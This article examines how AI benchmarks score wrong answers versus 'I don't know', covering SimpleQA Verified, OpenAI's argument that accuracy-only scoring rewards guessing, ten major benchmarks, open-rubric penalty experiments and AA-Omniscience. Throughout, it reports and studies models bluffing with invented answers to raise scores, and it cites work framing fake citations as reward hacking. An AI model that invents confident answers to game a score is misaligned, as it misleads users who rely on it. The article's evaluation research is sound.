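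Attempted accuracy doesn't show which model knows more either. Claude's is far higher (54.1% against 28.7%), but Claude answered only about a third of the questions, probably the ones it found easiest. If both models answer all 1,000, they are compared on the same questions, so the difference in accuracy reflects what they know.

The instruction also makes the test fairer. If a cautious model isn't told that wrong answers carry no penalty, it loses points for behavior that many users would want. Epoch AI's prompt is an open rubric, meaning that it includes the scoring rule, so a model that guesses is following the prompt.

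Knowledge and caution are also worth measuring separately because caution is easier to change. A company that builds a product on a model can make it more or less cautious with a few sentences in the prompt, as Epoch AI's results show, but it can't add facts to the model's memory that way. For someone choosing a model to build on, the model's knowledge may therefore matter more than how often it abstains by default. This argument is weaker for people who use a chatbot as it comes, because they get the default behavior.

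Accuracy is not a pure measure of knowledge even when every model guesses. A model that has narrowed an answer down to five equally likely names will be right one time in five, and a lucky guess scores the same as a confident answer. An index of capability can reasonably count this partial knowledge. The exact wording of the prompt may also matter, as Epoch AI warns that small changes can sometimes alter results significantly. Its new scores for cautious models are not comparable with the ones Google published.

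### How many abstentions remain, and what their absence hides

The averages in the first two rows are simple means of the published rates.

| Protocol | Average abstention rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, Google's 2025 results | 22% (13 models) | o3 0.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 66.1% |
| FACTS Parametric, December 2025 | 17% (15 models) | Gemini 3 Pro 1.4%, GPT-5 mini 67.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI, bare question | 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 82% |
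| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI, with instruction | under 1% | – |

The averages come from different sets of models, and few of the models are close to them. In Google's SimpleQA Verified results, eight of the 13 models abstained on less than 6% of the questions and four on more than half. A model's abstention rate does seem repeatable when the questions and prompt stay the same. When Inspect Evals reran GPT-5 nano, it attempted 42.2% of the questions, exactly the share that Google had found. But the rate can change from one benchmark to another. GPT-5 abstained on 5.4% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 13.3% in FACTS Parametric, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 66.1% to 45.1%.

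Once abstentions almost disappear, the three grades become two. Epoch AI considers an admission of ignorance better than a wrong answer, and its grader still separates them, but there is hardly anything left to separate. If a model answers every question and gets a share *a* of them right, the share of wrong answers is 1 − *a*. Its score with an error penalty L is then

*a* − L(1 − *a*) = (1 + L)*a* − L,

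which rises with *a* whatever the penalty. Every value of L gives the same ranking as accuracy, and the F-score does too, because it also equals *a*. Rescoring the results with a penalty therefore can't reveal which model would be safer to rely on.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 500 of the 1,000 questions and would get nothing else right. Given only the question, one declines the remaining 500 and the second invents answers to them, so their net scores are 50 and 0. Under Epoch AI's instruction, both answer everything, and both score 50% on accuracy and 0 on net score. The test measures their knowledge correctly but doesn't show whether either would decline questions it can't answer.

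An evaluator could measure both by asking every question twice, first without the instruction and then with it. The second run would give the model's accuracy when it guesses. Comparing the runs would show how often it guessed correctly on questions it had first declined. The model abstained in the right places if nearly all of those guesses were wrong, and was too cautious if many were right. Epoch AI already ran the tests needed for this comparison when it chose its wording, by asking 12 models both versions of each question.

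## Ten influential benchmarks and what they give for "I don't know"

SimpleQA and its successors at least record abstentions, but most of the benchmarks that developers cite when they release a model do not. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps hallucination persist. OpenAI released their paper as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They prove that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, show that nearly all of ten influential benchmarks score this way, and conclude that adding a few tests that penalize wrong answers won't be enough. The proof is sound and the survey is convincing, but the conclusion depends on how developers use benchmark scores, for which the evidence is weaker.

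### The proof

Kalai and colleagues call the result Observation 1. It applies to any question where every response scores 1 or 0, abstentions always score 0, and at least one response scores 1. The model is given these rules but not the right answer.

Suppose there are *n* plausible responses, one of which must be right. The model assigns each a probability of being correct, and these probabilities add up to at least 1, since several wordings may count as correct. At least one response therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more, which gives it an expected score above zero. An abstention scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

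The proof doesn't quantify the benefit of guessing. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it correctly. On 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would score higher on accuracy than a model that abstained on all of them.

Some tests do give credit for "I don't know" because it is the correct answer. One bias benchmark asks which of two people seen fleeing a bombing probably planted the bomb, and the model gets the point for saying it can't tell. Such questions are rare in the rankings that get the most attention.

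### The survey

In mid-2025, the team examined four leaderboards. Stanford's HELM Capabilities combined five benchmarks, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combined six. Three benchmarks appeared on both, so together they covered eight. Of the other two leaderboards, one ranked models on SWE-bench and the other on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which brings the total to ten.

| Benchmark | Task | How a response scores | Credit for "I don't know" |
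|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
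| HLE | Expert-level academic questions | Multiple choice or match | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | Check of each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported problems in real software | Code passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Grader's mark from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Guessing raises scores most easily on multiple-choice tests. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that 24% of HLE's 2,500 questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A model that knew nothing could therefore score up to 4.8% on average by choosing at random. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. These scores were low partly because contributors could submit only questions that leading models had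 failed. Still, a model that abstained on every question would have scored lower, at 0%.

Another language model grades the responses in four of the ten benchmarks. Such graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics, so a bluff can earn a point even when it is wrong.

IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions about its form, not whether it is true. A typical task is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without using commas. "I don't know" could conceivably earn some credit because it contains no commas, and a summary full of invented facts could pass.

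WildBench is the only one of the ten where an abstention can earn credit by design, and even there it may score less than a hallucination. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem. A "fair" response with some issues gets 5 or 6, and the instructions list factual errors and hallucinations among those issues. "I don't know" probably belongs in the lower band. If so, abstaining isn't worthwhile at any confidence level, because even an answer certain to be flawed scores higher. This is Kalai and colleagues' reading of the instructions. They did not measure how graders treat abstentions in practice, and a grader might put a badly wrong answer in a lower band.

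Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the team chose them for their prominence. But two other reports suggest that they chose well. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual review of the field, included six of the ten. The AI Index also noted that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

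### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE also measures overconfidence. Its prompt instructs the model to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the calibration error summarizes the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model states 80% confidence on a group of questions and gets 10% of them right, the gap for that group is 70 points. The benchmark combines the gaps as a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

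HLE's creators treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error can't replace a count of wrong answers. The model described earlier, which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, has no calibration error. A model that always states 0% confidence but answers every question correctly has the maximum error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

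The published results show a milder version of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet have similar calibration errors, 72% and 75%, but Gemini got 21.6% of the questions right and Claude 7.8%. If both answered every question, Claude gave about 14 more wrong answers per 100. The calibration errors hardly differ because they measure how much each model overstated its chances of being right.

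Stating low confidence is also a poor substitute for withholding an answer. Some users ignore warnings, so "probably 14 March, but I'm only 5% sure" may harm them as much as the date alone.

An evaluator could still make better use of the confidence figures by applying a penalty and its threshold to them, as Wang and colleagues did. That would show how useful the model's confidence is, but not whether the model would abstain on its own.

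### Would a few penalized benchmarks be enough?

Observation 1 and the survey show that abstaining lowers scores on most prominent benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues infer that new hallucination tests "may not suffice". In the preprint, they contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word barely affects other scores. Because abstaining lowers most other scores, OpenAI expects one good hallucination test to have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

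Whether that is right depends on how many tests a developer counts and how heavily it weights them. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini trails o4-mini by 4.6 points on accuracy and leads by 51.4 on net score. Suppose a developer took a simple average of its benchmarks, and caution lowered the score on every accuracy test by 4.6 points. The gain on one net-score test would then outweigh the losses on 11 accuracy tests, which is barely enough to offset the ten in the survey and far too little to offset hundreds. The actual loss will vary from test to test, but a few benchmarks that penalize errors can matter if they carry enough weight. One widely followed composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has added a penalty for factual errors.

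The calculation also assumes that a model is equally cautious on every test, but it needn't be. Epoch AI's short instruction to guess nearly eliminated abstentions on SimpleQA Verified. A developer could train a model to choose an option in every multiple-choice test and still decline to name a stranger's birthday. The model would lose no points to abstention on GPQA or MMLU-Pro, and those benchmarks would no longer discourage caution where it matters.

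There is some evidence that habits spread from one kind of task to another. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which training on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, although the training data contained no tools. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, though this figure is based on only two pairs of models.

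Both results concern training, whereas a leaderboard mainly affects which finished models look best. Ravikumar separates these two influences and adds a third, the company's decision about how its product should behave. He expects new scoring rules to mainly affect the choice between finished models. They would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark, and they would not change the product decision. This claim is narrower than OpenAI's, and the evidence supports it better.

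### Objections to blaming leaderboards

Some developers have accepted lower scores to make their models more cautious. Microsoft kept the training that lowered phi-4's F-score. OpenAI published a comparison in which its newer small model had slightly lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini but abstained far more often.

In *Good leaderboards gamed*, Reiter (2025) discusses how large vendors game Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench, the two leaderboards he respected most, and argues that high positions are worth real money, especially from investors. This is good evidence that developers want to rank highly, but it doesn't show that they make models less cautious to do so. Kalai and colleagues come closer to showing this. They had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, which reduced errors but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who cares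 about accuracy would have a reason to leave out such a check, though Kalai and colleagues don't document a case where one did.

Their analysis also doesn't show how much of the problem is due to incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name two causes, missing knowledge and rewards for answering, without separating them empirically. A model may invent a reference because it can't recall the real one, because training has taught it always to supply one, or for both reasons. New scoring rules would address only the second cause.

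The survey also groups together tests in which a guess means different things. Ravikumar notes that a blind guess always has a positive expected score in multiple choice, but in code and open mathematics the model needs some idea of the solution. A failed repair to a program is also easier to detect than a wrong birth date, because a programmer can run the tests. The case for penalizing errors is therefore weaker on SWE-bench than on a test of facts. It still applies, because a repair with a 20% chance of working has a higher expected score than an admission of failure, and somebody has to check the 80% of such repairs that fail.

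Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, continue patterns of text and have no internal way to tell fact from plausible fiction. A transformer must always produce some continuation, so in their view it never chooses between guessing and abstaining. They argue that better benchmarks could teach it to write "I don't know" more often, but not when to do so. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

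The argument goes too far, because "I don't know" is also a continuation and models produce it selectively. In the experiments on four models described earlier, a model's confidence predicted which questions it would decline. GPT-5-mini also makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, without an external checker. The oracle shows that checking claims works where someone has compiled the relevant facts, which is useful but doesn't rule out other remedies. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that incentives can't supply missing knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

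OpenAI's announcement traces hallucinations to the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but claims that they discourage developers from removing them. This position is more careful than Russ Abbott suggests in a newsletter post about the announcement, where he objects that the company confuses producing fluent language with producing true statements and then claims to have found the source of hallucinations.

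Wei Xing, an academic writing for The Conversation, objects on commercial grounds that users want confident answers and that a model needs more computing power to assess its certainty than to guess. If so, developers would have reasons to prefer guessing even if every leaderboard penalized errors. On computing power, OpenAI replies that recognizing one's limits can be easy. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. That works for whole subjects, but less well for a single obscure date in a subject the model has otherwise learned. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested supports Xing on this point, since it needed two answers and a comparison for every question. OpenAI has no answer to the point about users wanting confident answers, which better scoring can't change.

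### The ten benchmarks in 2026

None of the ten benchmarks appears to have changed its scoring to credit abstentions. Where a benchmark's status has changed, it was because models had become too capable for it, its tasks were faulty or its leaderboard had closed.

| Benchmark | Status | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Saturated, according to HLE's creators; no credit for abstaining | January and April 2026 |
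| MATH | Saturated, according to HLE's creators; no credit for abstaining | January and April 2026 |
| HLE | Accuracy still the main score, with calibration error beside it | January 2026 |
| SWE-bench | OpenAI stopped using the Verified version; no change to credit abstentions | Early 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro, IFEval | No credit for abstaining; one of their two leaderboards stopped updating in 2025 | April 2026 |
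| BBH, MuSR | No credit for abstaining; their leaderboard stopped updating in 2025 | April 2026 |
| Omni-MATH | No credit for abstaining | April 2026 |
| WildBench | Partial credit, possibly less than for a hallucinated answer | April 2026 |

The April 2026 entries come from the *Nature* article, which largely repeats the mid-2025 survey, so one of these benchmarks may have changed since. A general shift seems unlikely, because in September 2026 Ravikumar examined four other well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and found that all four still gave no points for declining to answer. He was still proposing three-way scoring as a reform.

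A new benchmark may reward the same thing as the one it replaces. HLE was built because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, and its main score is still accuracy. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks were broken and could reject a correct solution. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, criticizes that benchmark too.

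Faulty questions also make it harder to add penalties. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues (2025) that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. If each of those errors led the grader to reject a right answer, a model that answered every question correctly would have a measured accuracy of 93.5%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score would fall to 74, and it could do better by abstaining on questions it had answered correctly. A benchmark with that many faults would need a more accurate answer key before a large penalty was fair.

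## Telling the model the penalty: the open-rubric experiment

A model can adjust its caution to a penalty only if it is told the penalty. Most benchmarks that subtract points for errors give the model only the question. Kalai and colleagues call this a closed rubric and recommend an open rubric, which states in the prompt how a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention will be scored. Their *Nature* article tests both rubrics with four leading models. The ranking changes once errors lose points, but the models still answer far too often when the penalty is high. Later experiments with other models had similar results. A sentence in the prompt can make a model much more or less cautious, but the size of the stated penalty has little effect.

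### From confidence targets to open rubrics

The 2025 preprint from OpenAI called the idea an "explicit confidence target". An evaluator would tell the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, the evaluator would instead ask the model for its best guess, as if it were taking an exam.

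Several human exams already work this way. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct points for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The instructions state the deduction, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

The preprint suggests three thresholds and gives a penalty for each: 1 for t = 0.5, 2 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The penalty of 2 is an error, because 0.75/0.25 is 3, the value used in the *Nature* experiment. An evaluator who copied it would give the model contradictory instructions. A model that is 70% confident should abstain under the 0.75 threshold, but with a penalty of 2 it would gain 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points on average by answering. With a penalty of 3, it would lose 0.2 points on average.

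OpenAI credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with "risk-informing" prompts that already told models the penalty for wrong answers, but notes that most earlier work on hallucination left it out of the instructions. The preprint also proposes adding confidence targets to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

The main practical argument for an open rubric is that developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden penalty, because the right value depends on the use. A developer whose model did badly could always object that the evaluator chose the wrong value. If the prompt states the penalty, every model receives the same information, and even an arbitrary or random value gives a fair test.

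### Why one model can be best at every penalty

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and its confidence is accurate. Its confidence in its answer is 95% for 40 of them, 60% for another 30 and 20% for the last 30. Under a closed rubric, it has to use one level of caution. The table gives its expected score for three fixed policies and for a policy that follows the stated penalty.

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
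|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer when at least 60% sure | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| Answer only when 95% sure | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Apply the threshold for the stated penalty | 62 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

No fixed policy scores best under every penalty, so a developer who doesn't know which penalty an evaluator will use has to guess. Three developers with equally knowledgeable models could each come first on a different leaderboard. A model that adjusts its cut-off to the stated penalty matches the best fixed policy in every column.

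OpenAI calls this ability behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability. It has to give the most useful response of which it is at least t confident, and an evaluator can check this by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds. (The preprint's definition has the inequality backwards: it describes abstaining where the chance of being right is *greater* than the target.)

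Even with an open rubric, the ranking of models can change with the penalty. One model might answer more questions correctly overall while another is better at distinguishing its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, and the second could overtake the first as the penalty rises. But if the models follow the instruction, differences in default caution would no longer decide the order.

### The four-model experiment

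Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They tried each model with and without the two-answer check described earlier, which abstains when the answers disagree.

The instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, describe the procedure. Under the closed rubric, a model's answers can't depend on the penalty, so the team collected them once and rescored them at each value. The open rubric needs a new set of answers for every penalty, which comes to about 43,000 answers per model with two samples per question. GPT-4.1 graded them with SimpleQA's grading prompt, and the experiment cost $2,779 in model usage fees.

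The same instructions give GPT-5.2 in both the list of models and the table of costs, where the article has GPT-5. The results labelled GPT-5 therefore probably came from GPT-5.2.

On accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro leads the four models and Claude Opus 4.5 is last, with 0.37. With a penalty of 1, Claude rises to second with 0.07, ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4, one of which scores 0.05 and the other 0.02. Claude's lead over the closer of the two is small and may be chance, but the change from accuracy is large, because Claude trailed both by 12 points there. Gemini stays first, so a penalty of 1 doesn't simply favor whichever model abstains most.

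At penalties of 3 and 9, the scores without the mitigation fall below zero, so the models would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

Whether the two-answer check helps depends on the penalty. Suppose that, per 100 questions, it discards g right answers and b wrong ones. The score changes by

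L × b − g.

At L = 0 the check can never raise the score, and under the closed rubric it lowered the models' accuracy by up to 13 points. At a penalty of 1, a check that discards 13 right answers raises the score only if it also removes more than 13 wrong ones. That threshold falls to 4.3 at a penalty of 3 and to 1.4 at a penalty of 9. Under open rubrics with a penalty for errors, the check improved scores.

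That improvement also suggests that the models were not cautious enough on their own, since a model that already withheld its unreliable answers would have gained less from a second sample. The check is crude because it misses any mistake a model makes consistently. Terven and colleagues note this weakness in methods based on agreement between answers.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The prompt matters a lot even when the score is plain accuracy, as two smaller OpenAI models show. With no instruction about guessing, o4-mini scores 20.6% accuracy on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0%. Dividing this 4.6-point gap by the 56-point gap in wrong answers gives the break-even penalty of 0.08 mentioned earlier. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives about 61 more answers, but fewer than five more correct ones.

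GPT-5-mini isn't very cautious either. Only 43% of its answers are right, so even at a penalty of 1 it would score higher by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, it scores −46, compared with −210 for o4-mini.

To test whether o4-mini's higher accuracy reflected greater knowledge, Kalai and colleagues told the models to guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy. o4-mini had abstained on only 2.6% of the questions, so the instruction gave it little room to improve. GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before. If o4-mini's accuracy stayed the same, fewer than one in 13 of those additional answers had to be right for GPT-5-mini to take the lead.

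So GPT-5-mini ranks first when errors carry almost any penalty, and also when errors carry no penalty and the models are told so. o4-mini leads only when the evaluator scores by accuracy without telling the models, and its 4.6-point lead there reflects GPT-5-mini's reluctance to guess. Epoch AI's instruction to guess, described earlier, addresses the same problem across many models.

An accuracy figure published without its prompt can therefore mislead. If accuracy rises between two versions of a model, the newer one may have learned more facts, or someone may have changed a sentence in the test prompt. Publishing the abstention rate beside the accuracy would show the difference in behavior, but readers would also need the prompt to find its cause. Penalized scores have the same weakness, because a prompt that encourages guessing will lower the score of a model that would otherwise have abstained.

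### Permission to abstain and announced payoffs

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts. One only asked for an answer. Another told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The researchers' own prompt, also called I-CALM, asked for a confidence figure, listed five principles (such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence) and stated the payoffs: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention.

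Those payoffs make answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds 70%, which is (0.4 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) by the formula for arbitrary rewards. The last column below applies the payoffs to GPT-5 mini's results, per 100 questions.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Points under the I-CALM payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer requested | 97% | 53.3% | −5 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 45 |
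| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 34 |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | – | 40 |

Both additions changed the model's behavior substantially. With the prompt that announced the payoffs, the model scored fewer points than it would have by abstaining on every question, while with the simple instruction, which mentioned no payoffs, it scored more. Only 64.5% of the answers under I-CALM were right, so GPT-5 mini can't have been withholding every answer in which its confidence was below 70%, unless it was badly overconfident.

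Zong and colleagues are right not to judge the prompts by points alone, because the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. After each abstention, they made the model guess to see what it had withheld. The simple instruction prevented 88% of the errors that GPT-5 mini would otherwise have made, but kept only 47% of the answers it would have got right. I-CALM prevented 64% of the errors and kept 81% of the right answers. If an abstention scores zero, the two prompts tie at a penalty of about 1, with I-CALM better below that and the simple instruction better above it. The payoffs stated in the I-CALM prompt correspond to a penalty of 2.3, where the simple instruction scores higher.

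The effect of the simple instruction also varies widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions when given it, while Meta's small Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. An evaluator who used that instruction to compare the three models would mostly be measuring how each one interprets "uncertain". A numerical rule should remove this ambiguity. When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of their prompt, the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest influence on when models answered. This shows that models respond to the reward, but not that they calculate the right threshold from it.

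### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A direct way to test whether a model follows the rule is to ask it the same questions at different thresholds. If it does, it should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and a larger share of those answers should be right. Terven and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning switched off. The prompt told the model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeded a given threshold, and otherwise to reply "IDK". It included two examples, one showing that the model should answer when asked for the capital of France, and the other that it should reply "IDK" when asked for an integer that an unnamed person had privately chosen the day before.

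For comparison, they trained a separate copy of the model, the "selector", to judge whether a proposed answer was right. A program then showed an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold, so this method didn't require the model to follow an instruction. The table gives results for the same 200 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

| Stated threshold | Answered, prompt only | Wrong among answers, prompt only | Answered, with selector | Wrong among answers, with selector |
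|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% | 44.2% | 45.7% | 16.1% |
| 0.65 | 78.5% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 14.2% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.85 | 77.0% | 44.8% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | 43.0% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 75.0% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value made the prompted model withhold only six of its 156 answers, and its error rate hardly changed. At a threshold of 0.95, the penalty for a wrong answer is 19, and the model scores about −575 per 100 questions. On 200 questions from a second dataset, NQ-Open, the share of questions it answered fell from 59% to 53%, and about two thirds of its answers were wrong at every threshold.

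The grading was too strict because it required an exact match with a listed answer. The team reviewed 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right, so the true error rates are probably lower than those in the table. The grading doesn't affect how many questions the model chose to answer, and that count is the clearer evidence that the model mostly ignored the stated penalty.

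The selector's results show that the model contained information about which of its answers were reliable, at least on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the selector's average score was slightly below zero. The team had trained and adjusted it only on TriviaQA, and its estimates didn't carry over well enough to beat abstaining on every question.

Terven and colleagues also tried to teach the rule by reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt. In a control, the stated threshold varied in the same way, but the reward always used 0.75. Averaged over the two main test thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions before this training, 28% after the first version and 46% after the control. Yet raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share answered by only about two percentage points in either version. The training made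 the model more cautious overall without making it much more responsive to the threshold.

The reward scheme may explain part of this. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 point in both cases. With this training method, the model learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same question, so the threshold has no effect on what it learns unless those responses include both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues offer this as one difficulty, not an established cause, and results varied considerably between training runs.

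Qwen3-14B is far from the strongest model available, so its results alone don't justify a general conclusion. But in an experiment published earlier, Wang and colleagues also found that a range of models almost never abstained when told of penalties as high as 100. The below-zero scores in the *Nature* experiment are consistent with that.

Models do respond to plain instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining when told to guess, and abstained on most PopQA questions when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. But models seem to adjust only weakly to a particular number. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. These results support the claim that models can abstain, but give much less reason to expect that stating a threshold in the prompt will make a model abstain at the right point.

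This makes an open rubric more useful as a test, because it can reveal a failure that a closed rubric can't. But for now, someone who needs a specific error rate would do better to apply the threshold outside the model, as the selector does, and check it on the kind of questions users will ask.

### Limits of an open rubric

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a good score under an open rubric may be a poor guide to everyday use. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still bluff when no penalty is stated. A closed-rubric test measures that default behavior, so it remains worth running. Companies that build products on a model can benefit more from an open rubric, because they can include a confidence threshold in their standing instructions.

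The three outcomes are also crude. OpenAI calls them a "false trichotomy", though it considers them better than the false dichotomy of right and wrong. A date one day off gets the same score as one a century off, and a biography with one false sentence gets the same score as one with 20. A model can also express doubt without abstaining. If it is unsure of someone's birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn", which is less likely to be wrong than 30 September and more useful than no answer. It might also ask what the user means, since a question about phones could concern landlines or mobiles. A stated penalty gives the model a reason to choose such responses only if the grader can give them credit.

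## AA-Omniscience: one point lost for each wrong answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark on November 16, 2025. Its main score is the net score, so a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing. Only three of the 36 models in the launch results scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it can be low even if most of a model's answers are wrong.

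### Questions written by GPT-5

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. Most of the questions are for specialists. Examples in the grading instructions include which county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case, and which version of NumPy, a programming library, first allowed a particular kind of input.

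An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience, whereas people wrote SimpleQA's. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, turned them into short-answer questions, and revised or removed unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject. The agent also tried the questions on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

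People reviewed the output, but Jackson and colleagues don't estimate how many faulty questions remain. Wei and colleagues estimated 3% for SimpleQA. Faulty questions lower scores more when errors lose points, as the MMLU example showed. If 3% of AA-Omniscience's questions were faulty, a model that knew everything would score about 94.

Models answer from memory, without tools or documents. The prompt contains the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. This falls between a closed and an open rubric, because the prompt ranks abstentions above errors but omits the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile at 51% confidence, but answering only when sure is also a reasonable interpretation of the prompt. Some of the differences between models probably come from how they interpret the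 instruction, as in the PopQA experiment described earlier.

### Four grades

The grader sorts responses into four categories. The examples below respond to a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example, paraphrased | Points | Role in the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 | Left out |
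| Partially correct | 25 | 0 | Denominator only |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 | Numerator and denominator |
| Not attempted | I'm not certain without checking a source | 0 | Denominator only |

The "partially correct" grade is for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. These answers don't lose a point, but they earn no more than "I don't know".

The published instructions are not entirely consistent about near misses. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when it is 28 million. "1.5" loses a point when the reference answer is version 1.5.0, although the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete. One example also shows how a model can avoid the penalty by suggesting answers while saying it does not know. The response names two philosophers who might have proposed a thought experiment,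 one of whom is the right answer, but it counts as not attempted and neither gains nor loses a point.

The first grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Each model answers the full set once. When the team ran a sample of models ten times, the standard deviation of each model's score was below 0.005. That figure must refer to a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question moves the published score, which runs from −100 to 100, by 0.017 points. On the published scale, the standard deviation is below half a point, so a second run would rarely change the order of two models that are several points apart.

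### Three formulas that fit together

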